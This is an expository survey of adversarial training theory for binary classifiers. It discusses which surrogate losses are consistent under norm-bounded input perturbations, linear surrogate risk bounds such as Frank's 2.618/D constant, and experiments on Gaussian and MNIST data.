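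Frank and Niles-Weed show that an attack that is optimal for the exponential loss is also optimal for every other loss their theorem covers. The best score for the exponential loss is ½·ln(η/(1−η)), which rises strictly with η. An optimal attack therefore moves each input with label +1 to the point in its ball where the label +1 is least likely after the attack, and each input with label −1 to the point where +1 is most likely. For any other loss, the best score can be chosen so that it never falls as η rises, so the same points are the worst ones. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another, since the attack depends on the data and not on a particular network. This is plausible, but real networks may be far from the minimum of the surrogate risk, and the theorem does not apply there.

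### What a minimising sequence has to do

Fix a loss φ and an optimal attack for it. By the second theorem, the smallest surrogate risk under attack equals the smallest ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. The excess surrogate risk of any classifier f is therefore the sum of two gaps:

- the attack gap, which is the surrogate risk of f under attack minus its ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data;
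- the classifier gap, which is the ordinary surrogate risk of f on the attacked data minus the smallest value that any classifier achieves there.

Since neither gap can be negative, both tend to 0 if the excess surrogate risk of a sequence f₁, f₂, … tends to 0. As the classifier gap shrinks to 0, f_n comes close to minimising the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data, and as the attack gap shrinks to 0, the fixed attack becomes nearly as damaging to f_n as any attack chosen against it.

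Frank and Niles-Weed call this approximate complementary slackness. In optimisation, complementary slackness conditions link the solution of a minimisation problem to the solution of its matching maximisation problem. The usual conditions concern exact solutions, but the approximate version also holds for sequences, which is essential because the failures of convex losses appear only in sequences.

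We can define the same two gaps with errors in place of losses, on the same attacked data. If both error gaps tend to 0, the robust error of f_n tends to the smallest ordinary error on the attacked data. By the easy half of the first minimax theorem, that value is no larger than the smallest robust error, so the robust error of f_n tends to its minimum. Consistency therefore follows if the error gaps tend to 0 whenever the loss gaps do.

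The classifier gap is simple to handle because the attacked data are fixed and f_n minimises an ordinary surrogate risk on them. If the loss is consistent without an attacker, the ordinary error on those data therefore also goes to its minimum. Losses that pass the test are consistent in this sense, as are the hinge, logistic and sigmoid losses.

### The jump at a score of 0

The difficulty comes from the attack gap. A continuous loss changes little when the margin moves from slightly above 0 to slightly below it, but the error jumps from 0 to 1. The fixed attack may therefore raise the loss almost as much as the worst attack does while causing far fewer errors.

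The two-input example shows this. Suppose the classifier gives the score 0.01 to every point up to and including 0.5, and −0.01 to every point beyond. The optimal attack moves both inputs to 0.5, where the classifier gets the label +1 right and the label −1 wrong, so its error on the attacked data is 1/2. But an attacker who knows this classifier would move the input 0 to 0.55, where the score is −0.01, and still move the input 1 to 0.5. The classifier then gets both labels wrong, so its robust error is 1.

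With the hinge loss, the attacker's better move raises the loss at input 0 only slightly, from 0.99 to 1.01. The table gives the two gaps for this classifier under four losses.

| Loss | Classifier gap | Attack gap | Excess surrogate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.231 | 0.002 | 0.233 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

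In every row, the attack gap is tiny when measured in the surrogate loss but 1/2 when measured in errors. If we shrink the score from 0.01 towards 0, the excess hinge and sigmoid risks tend to 0 while the robust error stays at 1, as with the uniform ball in the previous section. The classifier gap tends to φ(0) − C*(1/2), which is 0.231 for the shifted sigmoid and 0.5 for the ρ-margin loss, so these classifiers do not form a minimising sequence for either loss.

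Passing the test therefore rules out the troublesome classifiers through the classifier gap, by ensuring that scores near 0 incur a high loss on the attacked data. It does not enlarge the attack gap.

### How the zero-margin condition avoids the jump

As the previous section showed, a loss that passes has an interval from −c to c in which every score has an expected loss at least δ above the minimum, for every η. To find c, Frank and Niles-Weed take a, the smallest non-negative score that minimises the expected loss at even odds, and let k be halfway between φ(0) and φ(a). Then c is the largest margin at which the loss is at least k. This makes φ(c) smaller than φ(0), which is needed later in the argument. It also puts c strictly between 0 and a, so no score from −c to c is a minimiser for any η. The excess expected loss is therefore positive for all η from 0 to 1 and all scores from −c to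 c. It is also continuous in both, and both ranges are closed, so it has a positive minimum, δ. For the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, this gives the earlier values, c = 1/2 and δ = 1/4. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, a is infinite but c is about 1.55.

The classifier gap is the average, over the attacked data, of the excess expected loss at the score f_n(x). Every attacked input with a score between −c and c adds at least δ times its probability, so

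probability of a score between −c and c on the attacked data ≤ classifier gap / δ.

This probability tends to 0 as the classifier gap tends to 0. For example, under the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, a classifier with an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 gives scores between −1/2 and 1/2 to at most 4% of the attacked data.

Let x be an input with label +1, and let x′ be the point to which the optimal attack moves it. Suppose f_n makes a robust mistake at x, so that some point in the ball around x has a score of 0 or less. We want to show that f_n is almost always wrong at x′ too.

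1. Since φ never rises as the margin grows, the worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0).
2. The attack gap for the label +1 is the average difference between the worst loss in the ball and the loss at x′. The difference is never negative, so when the average tends to 0, the probability that it is φ(0) − φ(c) or more also tends to 0. Except on a set of vanishing probability, the loss at x′ is therefore greater than φ(c).
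3. A loss greater than φ(c) means a score less than c.
4. Scores between −c and c have vanishing probability on the attacked data. The score at x′ is therefore below −c, except on a set of vanishing probability, and f_n is wrong at x′.

For the label −1, the same steps work with the signs reversed. So almost every robust mistake is also a mistake at the point the optimal attack produces, and the attack gap in errors tends to 0. Both error gaps therefore tend to 0, so f_n minimises the robust error in the limit, which completes the proof.

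Steps 1 to 3 also work for the hinge and the unshifted sigmoid, with any small c above 0. Step 4 fails because no δ exists. For these losses, as for every loss that fails the test, a score of 0 has the lowest expected loss at even odds. The classifier gap can then vanish while the scores at the attacked points stay between 0 and c, and the classifier can be right at such a point but wrong at a neighbouring one.

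The failure can occur only if the attacked data include inputs where the two labels are about equally likely. An attacker benefits from producing such data because an even mixture is the hardest to classify. In the two-input example, all of the attacked data are of this kind.

### What was already known about shifted odd losses

Meunier and colleagues had most of this argument a year earlier. They found that odd losses, shifted or not, that run from 1 down to 0 have the same optimal risk as the 0-1 loss. This follows from the minimax theorems. For these losses, as for the ρ-margin loss, C*(η) = min(η, 1−η), so the right-hand sides of the two theorems are the same function of the attack. For the same reason, the surrogate loss and the 0-1 loss have the same optimal attacks, which they also proved.

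The proof starts from Pydi and Jog's theorem for the robust error and does not need the general minimax theorem for surrogates, which was not yet available. If a classifier's robust error is nearly minimal, we can replace its scores by a or −a, according to their sign, for some large a. Its loss is then φ(a), which is close to 0, on every input where it makes no robust mistake, and at most 1 on the others, so its surrogate risk is at most its robust error plus φ(a). The smallest surrogate risk is therefore no larger than the smallest robust error. The inequality for moved data, together with Pydi and Jog's theorem, gives the other direction.

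Their weaker guarantee, that a minimising sequence reaches the lowest possible error against an optimal attack, concerns only the classifier gap. It does not control the attack gap, and no guarantee can do so without a positive shift.

The proof that confirmed Meunier and colleagues' conjecture only requires scores at the attacked points to stay outside a fixed interval around 0. This is a much weaker condition than the infinite scores they expected the shift to force.

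### An earlier claim that was too strong

Frank and Niles-Weed had themselves given a different answer in a 2022 preprint, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*. It states that, when the class distributions have densities, a loss is consistent under attack if and only if it is consistent without an attacker. This would make the hinge and logistic losses consistent on all such data, and the preprint also lists the sigmoid loss as consistent. The claim is wrong, because the uniform distribution on a ball has a density and none of these three losses is consistent on it.

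The preprint's error is its claim that a sequence minimises the robust error exactly when it minimises the conditional probability of a mistake at almost every attacked input. This criterion covers the classifier gap but omits the attack gap. In the uniform-ball example, both labels are equally likely at every attacked input, so every classifier meets the criterion, including those whose robust error is 1.

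One result in the preprint still holds, a direct inequality between the excess robust error and the excess surrogate risk for the ρ-margin loss. Its proof compares only the optimal values of the two risks and does not use the faulty criterion. The inequality implies that the ρ-margin loss is consistent under attack on every distribution whose classes have densities. A correct proof for one loss on a large class of distributions therefore existed in 2022, before the complete characterisation. The 2023 paper does not cite the preprint, so a reader who finds only the preprint could easily conclude that the unshifted sigmoid is safe.

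### Other kinds of perturbation

Frank and Niles-Weed note that their technique also works for attackers not limited by a norm, provided that similar minimax theorems hold and optimal attacks exist for the set of allowed perturbations. The only geometric fact the rest of the argument uses is that the attacker could have reached the attacked point x′ from x.

Some of the necessary theorems also hold outside ordinary vector spaces. Pydi and Jog proved theirs for a wide class of metric spaces with the midpoint property, meaning that any two points have a third point exactly halfway between them. In the same setting, Meunier and colleagues proved a minimax theorem, with an optimal attack, for shifted odd losses that run from 1 to 0. Together with the steps above, this seems enough to prove those losses consistent in such spaces, though neither paper says so.

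The midpoint property fails for discrete inputs. If the distance between two texts is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, no text lies halfway between two that differ by one edit. Proving that these losses are consistent against an attacker who changes characters or swaps words would first require a suitable minimax theorem.

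## How closely does the surrogate risk bound the robust error?

Consistency only describes what happens as the excess surrogate risk tends to 0. Training stops before the excess reaches 0, and consistency doesn't bound the robust error at that point. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) makes this objection to all consistency results, because classifiers learned from finite samples are only approximate minimisers.

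A consistent loss could in principle be useless. Suppose the excess robust error could be as large as 1/ln(1/z) when the excess surrogate risk is z. This bound tends to 0 with z, as consistency requires. But at z = 0.000001 the bound is still about 0.07, and reducing it to 0.01 would require z = e^(−100), which no training run could reach.

A surrogate risk bound rules this out. It is an inequality of the form

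excess robust error ≤ G(excess surrogate risk),

which holds for every classifier, with a function G that tends to 0 at 0. Without an attacker, G(z) = z for the hinge loss, by the argument in the first section, and Bartlett and colleagues found G(z) = √z for the squared hinge loss. An excess risk of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an error within 0.0001 of the best for the hinge loss, but only within 0.01 for the squared hinge loss.

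### The ρ-margin loss

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed proved the simplest possible bound under attack:

excess robust error ≤ excess surrogate risk.

It holds for every distribution, every ε and every ρ. The proof needs two facts.

1. The robust error of any classifier is at most its surrogate risk. Since the ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, the worst loss in a ball is 1 if the attacker can cause a mistake there, and at least 0 if not. Averaging over the inputs gives the claim.
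2. The smallest surrogate risk equals the smallest robust error. For a positive score α, the conditional risk is η·φ(α) + (1−η), which is lowest, at 1−η, once α reaches ρ. Negative scores similarly give η at best, and a score of 0 gives 1. So C*(η) = min(η, 1−η), and the two smallest values are then equal by the minimax theorems, as the previous section explained.

Subtracting the common minimum from both sides of the inequality in the first fact gives the bound.

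For example, suppose that the smallest possible robust error is 0.20 and that training reaches a surrogate risk of 0.23. The excess surrogate risk is 0.03, so the robust error is at most 0.23, within 0.03 of the best. In practice we don't know the smallest possible robust error, but the first fact still gives the limit of 0.23, provided that the surrogate risk is computed at the true worst point in each ball and not just the worst point that an attack algorithm found.

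The constant 1 in the bound cannot be made smaller. If the smallest margin in every ball is either negative or at least ρ, the worst loss is 1 or 0 and the two risks are equal. Otherwise the surrogate risk is higher, because correct predictions whose smallest margin is between 0 and ρ also add to it.

The same proof works for any continuous, non-increasing loss that equals 1 up to margin 0 and tends to 0 for large margins, since the calculation of C* uses only these properties. Examples include the squared hinge loss capped at 1 and the shifted ramp when τ is at least 1.

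### Why the shifted sigmoid needs another proof

The shifted sigmoid satisfies the second fact, because its C*(η) is also min(η, 1−η). It does not satisfy the first, because its value at margin 0 is 1/(1 + e^(−τ)), which is below 1 for every τ. With τ = 1, an input whose worst margin is −0.1 counts as 1 in the robust error but only 0.75 in the surrogate risk. The surrogate risk can therefore be lower than the robust error.

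Dividing the loss by φ(0) lifts it above the 0-1 loss again, but it also raises the smallest surrogate risk. Writing R* for the smallest robust error, and using 1/φ(0) = 1 + e^(−τ), we get

excess robust error ≤ (1 + e^(−τ)) · excess surrogate risk + e^(−τ)·R*.

The last term does not shrink as training proceeds. It is 0.074 when τ = 1 and R* = 0.2, so this inequality does not prove consistency.

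The leftover vanishes when R* = 0, meaning that some classifier classifies correctly under every attack, as happens when the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Frank proves that when R* = 0, the excess robust error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0), for every continuous, non-increasing loss that has φ(0) > 0 and tends to 0 for large margins. The factor 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss, 1.44 for the logistic loss and 1.37 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, so convex losses do as well as the non-convex ones on such data.

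### A linear bound for every loss that passes the test

Frank and Niles-Weed left open whether other losses had bounds like the one for the ρ-margin loss. Frank answered this in 2025. Let D be the difference φ(0) − C*(1/2), which is positive exactly when a loss passes the zero-margin test. For every continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to 0 for large margins and passes the test,

excess robust error ≤ (2.618/D) · excess surrogate risk,

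where 2.618 stands for (3+√5)/2. The bound covers all distributions on vectors and all values of ε. Without an attacker, the corresponding bound has 1 in place of 2.618.

A linear bound is unusual for a smooth loss. Zhong proves that when there is no attacker, the bound for smooth margin losses grows like a square root near 0, under mild assumptions. The shifted sigmoid is smooth but has a linear bound, so it must violate at least one of those assumptions.

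Frank leaves open the question of how good the new bounds are. The uniform-ball example from the section on the zero-margin test partly answers it. The classifiers f_n in that example have an excess robust error of 1/2, and their excess surrogate risk tends to D. So no linear bound can have a constant below 1/(2D), and Frank's constant is at most 5.24 times the best possible one. The table gives both constants and shows how small the excess surrogate risk must be for Frank's bound to guarantee a robust error within 0.03 of the best.

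| Loss | D | Lowest conceivable constant, 1/(2D) | Frank's constant, 2.618/D | Excess surrogate risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | 0.025 | 20 | 105 | 0.0003 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.231 | 2.2 | 11.3 | 0.0026 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 5 | 0.493 | 1.01 | 5.3 | 0.0057 |
| Shifted ramp, τ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 10.5 | 0.0029 |
| ρ-margin, any ρ | 0.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.0057 |

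For the ρ-margin loss, the direct proof gives the smallest possible constant, 1, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.03 guarantees a robust error within 0.03 of the best. Frank's general argument gives a bound 5.24 times looser for this loss, and it may well be similarly loose for the shifted sigmoid. The dependence on D is real, though. A shifted sigmoid with τ = 0.1 passes the test, but on the uniform ball its excess surrogate risk can be 0.025 while the robust error is 0.5 above the best.

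### Where the constant 2.618 comes from

Frank's proof makes the earlier consistency proof quantitative, using the same optimal attack and two gaps, the attack gap and the classifier gap. Let x be an input with label +1, and let x′ be the point to which the optimal attack moves it. Choose a score β above 0, to be fixed below. There are three cases.

- The classifier is wrong at x′, or right everywhere in the ball around x. The fixed attack then finds a mistake whenever there is one, and the bound for ordinary classification on the attacked data applies, with constant 1/D.
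- The classifier is wrong somewhere in the ball but gives x′ a score of at least β. The worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0) and the loss at x′ is at most φ(β), so this input adds at least φ(0) − φ(β) to the attack gap.
- The classifier is wrong somewhere in the ball and gives x′ a score between 0 and β. Whichever label x′ has, the margin there is below β, so the expected loss is at least φ(β). The best expected loss is at most C*(1/2), so this input adds at least φ(β) − C*(1/2) to the classifier gap.

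A score just above 0 makes the attack gap tiny, as with the hinge loss, but the classifier gap large. A score well above 0 does the reverse. The proof uses a β for which neither case is much worse than the other.

Let φ(β) = φ(0) − tD for some t between 0 and 1. When the score is at least β, the attack gap times 1/(tD) bounds the missed mistake. When the score is below β, the classifier gap times (1 + 1/(1−t))/D bounds the missed mistake plus any error at x′ beyond the unavoidable one. Raising t lowers the first constant and raises the second. They are equal at t = 0.382, where both are 2.618/D. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, β is then about 0.41.

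The argument charges the worst case of every step to every input, so there is probably room to improve the constant.

### Losses that fail the test

For a loss with D = 0, such as the hinge, logistic or unshifted sigmoid loss, no bound can hold on all distributions, because such a bound would make the loss consistent, and these losses are not. Any bound for them must therefore depend on the data after an optimal attack, including how often the two labels are then almost equally likely.

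The easiest case is when they never are. Suppose that, after an optimal attack, the probability of the label +1 at every input differs from 1/2 by at least s. Statisticians call this Massart's noise condition. Frank shows that the linear bound then holds with C*(1/2 − s) in place of C*(1/2):

excess robust error ≤ 2.618/(φ(0) − C*(1/2 − s)) · excess surrogate risk,

as long as the denominator is positive. For the hinge loss the denominator is 2s, so the constant grows without limit as s tends to 0.

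In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie on two intervals of the real line that are at least 2ε apart. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. The attacker gains nothing by moving inputs, because a classifier can have a constant score on each interval and its surroundings. So s = 1/4, and the constant is 5.2 for the hinge loss, 20 for the logistic loss and 5.4 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1. Here the hinge loss has a slightly better guarantee than the shifted sigmoid, even though the shifted sigmoid is consistent on every distribution.

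The condition is hard to check because it applies to the data after the attack. Frank points to a distribution that meets it before the attack, but every optimal attack on that distribution creates inputs for which both classes are equally likely. It is an open question which distributions meet the condition after the attack.

A weaker assumption is that some optimal attack leaves zero probability on inputs with exactly even odds, though inputs may come as close to even odds as they like. Frank has a bound for this case too, for losses with D = 0 that are consistent without an attacker. Let H(z) be the probability that η′, the probability of the label +1 after the attack, is within z of 1/2. (If this is not a concave function of z, H is the smallest concave function above it.) Let Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*((1+θ)/2), which is simply θ for the hinge loss, and let u be the number with Ψ(u) equal to a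 sixth of the excess surrogate risk. Then

excess robust error ≤ 6·(u + √(−2e·H(u)·ln(2H(u)))).

As u tends to 0, H(u) and therefore the right-hand side also tend to 0. The formula is valid when H(u) is at most 1/(2e), about 0.18. Above that, Frank's derivation gives 1 instead of the square root, which makes the bound trivial because no error exceeds 1.

The guarantee is weak. For example, suppose two equally likely classes on the real line are normally distributed with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, and ε = 0.25. The optimal attack moves each class towards the other by ε, and Frank's estimate gives H(z) ≤ 32z. An excess hinge risk of 0.0001 then guarantees only that the robust error is within 0.85 of the best, and an excess of 0.000001 guarantees that it is within 0.11. As ε approaches 0.5, the attacked classes merge and the bound fails.

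Much of this weakness may come from the proof, and Frank describes the factor of 6 as an artefact of it. The bound guarantees some rate for convex losses on such data, but it is a poor guide to how they perform.

Some of the problem also comes from always thresholding the scores at 0. Frank cites Li and Telgarsky (2023), who bound the error of convex losses when the threshold can depend on the classifier. In the uniform-ball example, any threshold above 1/n turns f_n into a classifier that predicts −1 everywhere, which has the optimal robust error of 1/2.

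### What ρ and τ do

The bound for the ρ-margin loss has the same constant for every ρ, because changing ρ is equivalent to rescaling f, which makes no difference if f can be any function.

Real classifiers do not have unlimited scores. Suppose that no score can exceed B in size, and that ρ is larger than B. Even the most confident correct prediction then has a loss of 1 − B/ρ. For scores in this range,

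φ_ρ(α) = (1 − B/ρ) + (B/ρ)·φ_B(α),

where φ_ρ and φ_B are the margin losses with widths ρ and B. All differences in surrogate risk shrink by the factor B/ρ, and the bound becomes

excess robust error ≤ (ρ/B) · excess surrogate risk,

with the excess surrogate risk measured against the best classifier whose scores stay within B. With B = 1 and ρ = 4, an excess of 0.03 now allows a robust error 0.12 above the best. (For sets of classifiers with more structure, Zhong derives bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer.)

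A limit on how fast the score can change has a similar effect. Take the input 0 with label +1 and the input 1 with label −1, and let ε = 0.4. The attacker can move the first input to 0.4 and the second to 0.6. To bring the surrogate loss to 0, the score has to fall from ρ to −ρ between these points, which takes a slope of magnitude 10ρ. The classifier f(x) = 0.5 − x has a slope of magnitude 1, and its worst-case margin at each input is 0.1. Its robust error is 0, but its surrogate risk is 0.9 with ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.1, its surrogate risk is also 0.

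A large ρ thus penalises correct predictions with small margins, and a classifier with limited slope may give up accuracy on some inputs to gain margin on others. A small ρ avoids this but makes the loss steep, with a slope of −1/ρ between 0 and ρ. As ρ shrinks, the loss approaches the 0-1 loss it was meant to replace, and fewer inputs give the optimiser a gradient. The loss also becomes more sensitive to small changes in the scores, so its average over a finite sample is a less reliable estimate of the true surrogate risk. This is why standard generalisation bounds for margin losses contain a term proportional to 1/ρ.

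Rescaling the scores does not remove τ from the shifted sigmoid. Multiplying all scores by the same factor stretches the curve and its shift together, so the bound's constant depends on the shift relative to the curve's width. A shift of 1 on a sigmoid ten times as wide, 1/(1 + e^((α−1)/10)), is equivalent to τ = 0.1 on the standard one, and its constant is 105.

The apparent advantage of a large τ in the table above also depends on unlimited scores. Suppose that all scores lie between −1 and 1 and that every input has the label +1. With τ = 5, the best available classifier scores 1 everywhere and has a loss of 0.982, while a classifier that scores 0 everywhere, and so predicts −1, has a loss of 0.993. The second classifier is always wrong, but its excess surrogate risk is only 0.011, compared with 0.231 when τ = 1. When scores are limited, a large shift puts all the data on the flat upper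 part of the curve, where right and wrong predictions have nearly the same loss.

The theory does not yet determine which ρ or τ is best for a given amount of data. According to Frank, in the adversarial setting no one has studied how these bounds interact with the number of samples needed to estimate the surrogate risk.

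## When does a consistent loss beat a convex one?

Every convex loss fails the zero-margin test, but convex losses may still work well on distributions less extreme than the one in the proof. Non-convex losses are harder to minimise, so they are worth using only on data where convex losses do noticeably worse. Whether they do depends on how well the best classifier resists the attacker and how noisy the labels are.

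### When some classifier resists every attack

When the smallest possible robust error is 0, as when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, every margin loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack. Meunier and colleagues proved this before Frank's bound for such data, given in the previous section. Their theorem also covers the squared loss, which Frank's bound leaves out because that loss rises again beyond a margin of 1.

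This is because the balls around inputs with different labels almost never overlap, so the classifier's scores in one ball can be set without worsening those in another. The proof has two steps.

1. The smallest surrogate risk equals inf φ, the lowest value of the loss. This follows from replacing scores by a or −a, as in the earlier argument for odd losses, with φ(a) close to inf φ. The inputs with a robust mistake are too rare to matter.
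2. A loss that is consistent without an attacker must penalise a wrong sign when the label is certain. There is therefore some δ > 0 such that every score with the wrong sign costs at least inf φ + δ. Each robust mistake adds at least δ to the excess surrogate risk, so the robust error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by δ.

For a non-increasing loss that tends to 0 for large margins, δ is φ(0), and the result is Frank's bound.

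### When the best robust error is small but not zero

Few real problems allow a robust error of exactly 0. The same replacement of scores limits the damage when the smallest robust error, R*, is positive. Take a classifier that nearly achieves R* and replace its scores by ±a. Its loss is φ(a) on the inputs where it resists the attacker and φ(−a) on the rest, so with the best choice of a its surrogate risk is about C*(R*). If φ never rises as the margin grows, each robust mistake costs at least φ(0). For any minimising sequence, the robust error therefore ends up no higher than

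C*(R*)/φ(0).

For the hinge loss this limit is 2R*, so a hinge-trained classifier ends up with at most twice the best robust error. The factor of 2 is reached for the uniform ball, where R* is 1/2 and the robust error stays at 1. For the logistic loss the limit is the entropy of R* in bits, which is much weaker.

| Smallest robust error R* | Limit for the hinge loss | Limit for the logistic loss |
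|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.081 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.286 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.469 |

These limits are worst cases over all distributions with the given R*, and the convex losses probably come much closer to the best on most data. The limits also assume that the classifier can be any function and that training gets close to the smallest surrogate risk.

### When the labels are not too noisy

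Bao and colleagues assume Massart's noise condition for the data before the attack, whereas the earlier assumption was about the data after it. Their condition is that |2η−1| is at least some ξ > 0 at almost every input. They consider linear classifiers with a weight vector of length 1, and inputs of length at most 1. Since the attacker lowers every margin of such a classifier by ε, a prediction is robust only if its margin exceeds ε.

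Under this condition, the hinge loss is calibrated for linear classifiers for any ξ > 0, with or without a shift to the right. The logistic loss is calibrated if ξ is above tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.1 this threshold is about 0.05, so label probabilities must stay outside the range from 0.475 to 0.525.

The two losses differ because different scores minimise them. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is a straight line that falls towards the more likely label. The best score for an input x is therefore the largest that a linear classifier can give it, which is the length of x. If that length is above ε, the best prediction is robust. If not, no linear classifier is robust at x, so the hinge loss cannot make the robust error worse there. The expected logistic loss is instead lowest at the score ln(η/(1−η)), where x is long enough to reach it. At η = 0.51 this score is only 0.04, which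 an attacker with ε = 0.1 can push past 0. The condition ξ > tanh(ε/2) raises this score above ε.

The theorem concerns calibration and does not establish consistency. It considers each input alone, but a single weight vector has to work for all inputs. It also depends only on the unperturbed label probabilities, which may cause no problem when the probabilities under attack do. The two-input example meets the theorem's condition with ξ = 1, but at ε = 0.6 the hinge loss fails on it when the classifier can be any function.

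According to Frank's 2024 paper, under mild assumptions on the distribution, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in a suitable sense.

### Two Gaussian datasets

Bao and colleagues tested the ramp, sigmoid, hinge and logistic losses with linear classifiers on two artificial datasets in the plane. In twonorm, the classes are normally distributed around (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3) with a standard deviation of 0.1. In advnorm, the standard deviation is 0.142, and positive inputs whose coordinates add up to between 0 and 0.25 get the label −1, which puts a strip of mislabelled inputs right beside the boundary.

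Each dataset had 500 training and 500 test points. The experimenters ran 20 trials, each with 3,000 steps of gradient descent at a fixed step size of 0.01, and rescaled the parameters to length 1 after each step. They trained on unperturbed inputs, which is reasonable for linear classifiers because an attack that lowers every margin by ε has the same effect as shifting the loss further.

With the ramp and sigmoid losses, the excess robust error tended to 0 on both datasets. The logistic loss failed on both, and the hinge loss came close to the best robust error on twonorm but not on advnorm. In an illustration with advnorm data, 1.2% of the inputs lay within 0.1 of the ramp loss's boundary, compared with 10.4% for the hinge loss.

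The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss's success on twonorm, because η passes continuously through 1/2 there and Massart's condition fails for every ξ. Bao and colleagues suggest that the steepness of η near 1/2 matters, which is consistent with the twonorm data. There, η rises from 0.5 to 0.9 within a distance of 0.026 from the boundary, and only about 3 inputs in 100,000 have an η between 0.1 and 0.9. With so few ambiguous inputs, a loss that mishandles them can do little harm.

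The gap between the ramp and the hinge on advnorm is harder to interpret. For linear classifiers, Bao and colleagues found that the ramp is calibrated only if the shift τ lies between 1−ε and 1+ε. Their reported surrogate risks for the best robust classifier fit shifts of about 0.2 on twonorm and 0.5 on advnorm, both well below that range for small ε. On both datasets the hinge risk is exactly twice the ramp risk (0.778 against 0.389, and 1.100 against 0.550). This happens when every margin falls on the sloping part of the ramp, where the ramp is half the hinge loss with the same shift. If the training runs used these shifts, both losses would rank all reasonably good classifiers in the same order. The difference in outcome would then have another cause, such as the ramp's gradient being half as large under the same fixed step size.

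### Pairs of MNIST digits

The same paper also reports an experiment with linear classifiers that tell apart pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. The dataset for each pair contained 7,000 images of each digit. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduced every image to two numbers. The images were split at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and training ran for 1,000 iterations of gradient descent. All four losses had a shift of 0.5, and ε was 0.1 in the reduced space. The table gives the robust error, averaged over 50 trials.

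| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 vs 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.321 |
| 0 vs 2 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.281 |
| 0 vs 3 | 0.107 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.307 |
| 0 vs 4 | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
| 0 vs 5 | 0.233 | 0.340 | 0.233 | 0.269 |
| 0 vs 6 | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.287 |
| 0 vs 7 | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.302 |
| 0 vs 8 | 0.096 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.263 |
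| 0 vs 9 | 0.082 | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.279 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the non-convex losses, especially the ramp, outperform the convex ones. The difference is large for 0 against 1, but the ramp and the hinge are within 0.004 of each other on five of the nine pairs, and the hinge is slightly ahead on two of those.

The ramp's advantage is also weak evidence for the theory, because a shift of 0.5 is outside the range where the ramp is calibrated, which is 0.9 to 1.1 at ε = 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the sum φ(α) + φ(−α) is the same for every score between −0.5 and 0.5. When both labels are equally likely, the ramp's expected loss on an input of length 0.5 or less is therefore no lower for a robust prediction than for a non-robust one. Appendix E of the paper confirms the shift but does not give the scale of the two features, so it is unclear how many inputs this affects.

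A likelier explanation for the ramp's lead is that it is flat for margins below −0.5. In that range, a badly misclassified input has the same loss as a moderately misclassified one, whereas the hinge loss keeps rising, so a few outliers can move the boundary. Between −0.5 and 1.5 the ramp is again half the hinge. For 0 against 5, the two losses have the same robust error, ordinary error and standard errors, which suggests that they led to the same classifiers.

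The sigmoid loss is calibrated for linear classifiers at every positive shift, so it is the better test of the theory. It beats the hinge loss on two pairs, 0 against 1 and 0 against 7, and loses on the other seven. On 0 against 5, it has a higher robust error than even the logistic loss.

The logistic loss's poor results probably have little to do with attacks, because its error on unperturbed images is already between 0.184 and 0.229 on every pair. For 0 against 1, it misclassifies 23% of the unperturbed test images, while the sigmoid loss misclassifies 0.5% with the same kind of classifier. Unfinished optimisation could explain this, and the comparison might look quite different with properly trained logistic regression.

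### Two simulations in which calibrated losses fail

Awasthi and colleagues designed their simulations to show that calibration does not guarantee consistency for linear classifiers. They used two-dimensional classifiers with unit-length weight vectors and no intercept, and estimated every risk from 10 million samples.

In the Unit Circle data, the inputs are uniform on a circle of radius 1. The label is +1 on the right half, −1 on the lower left quarter, and −1 with probability 3/4 on the upper left quarter. The attack is very strong, with ε = 0.707. The best linear classifier points at 45° and has a robust error of 0.500. All four losses led to classifiers at about 7° to 8°. The three losses with fully reported results had robust errors of about 0.526.

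The label probabilities here are 0, 1/4 and 1, so Massart's condition holds with ξ = 1/2. By the theorem of Bao and colleagues, the hinge loss is then calibrated, but minimising it still does not give the best classifier. No margin exceeds 1, so the hinge loss is linear over all the margins that occur, and minimising it means maximising the average margin. The weight vector that does this points along the average of y·x, at 8.1°, which matches the hinge loss solution. The attack lowers all margins equally, so ε does not affect this choice of classifier.

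Even a linear classifier can reach a robust error of 0 on the Segments data. The positive inputs lie on a vertical segment from (0.109, 0) up to the unit circle, the negative inputs lie on its reflection through the origin, and ε is 0.1. The weight vector (1, 0) gives every input a margin of 0.109, which is slightly larger than ε, so the attacker cannot change any prediction.

| Loss | Angle of the fitted classifier | Robust error |
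|---|---|---|
| Hinge and ramp | 78° | about 0.078 |
| Sigmoid | 77° | 0.078 |
| Logistic | 76° | 0.076 |
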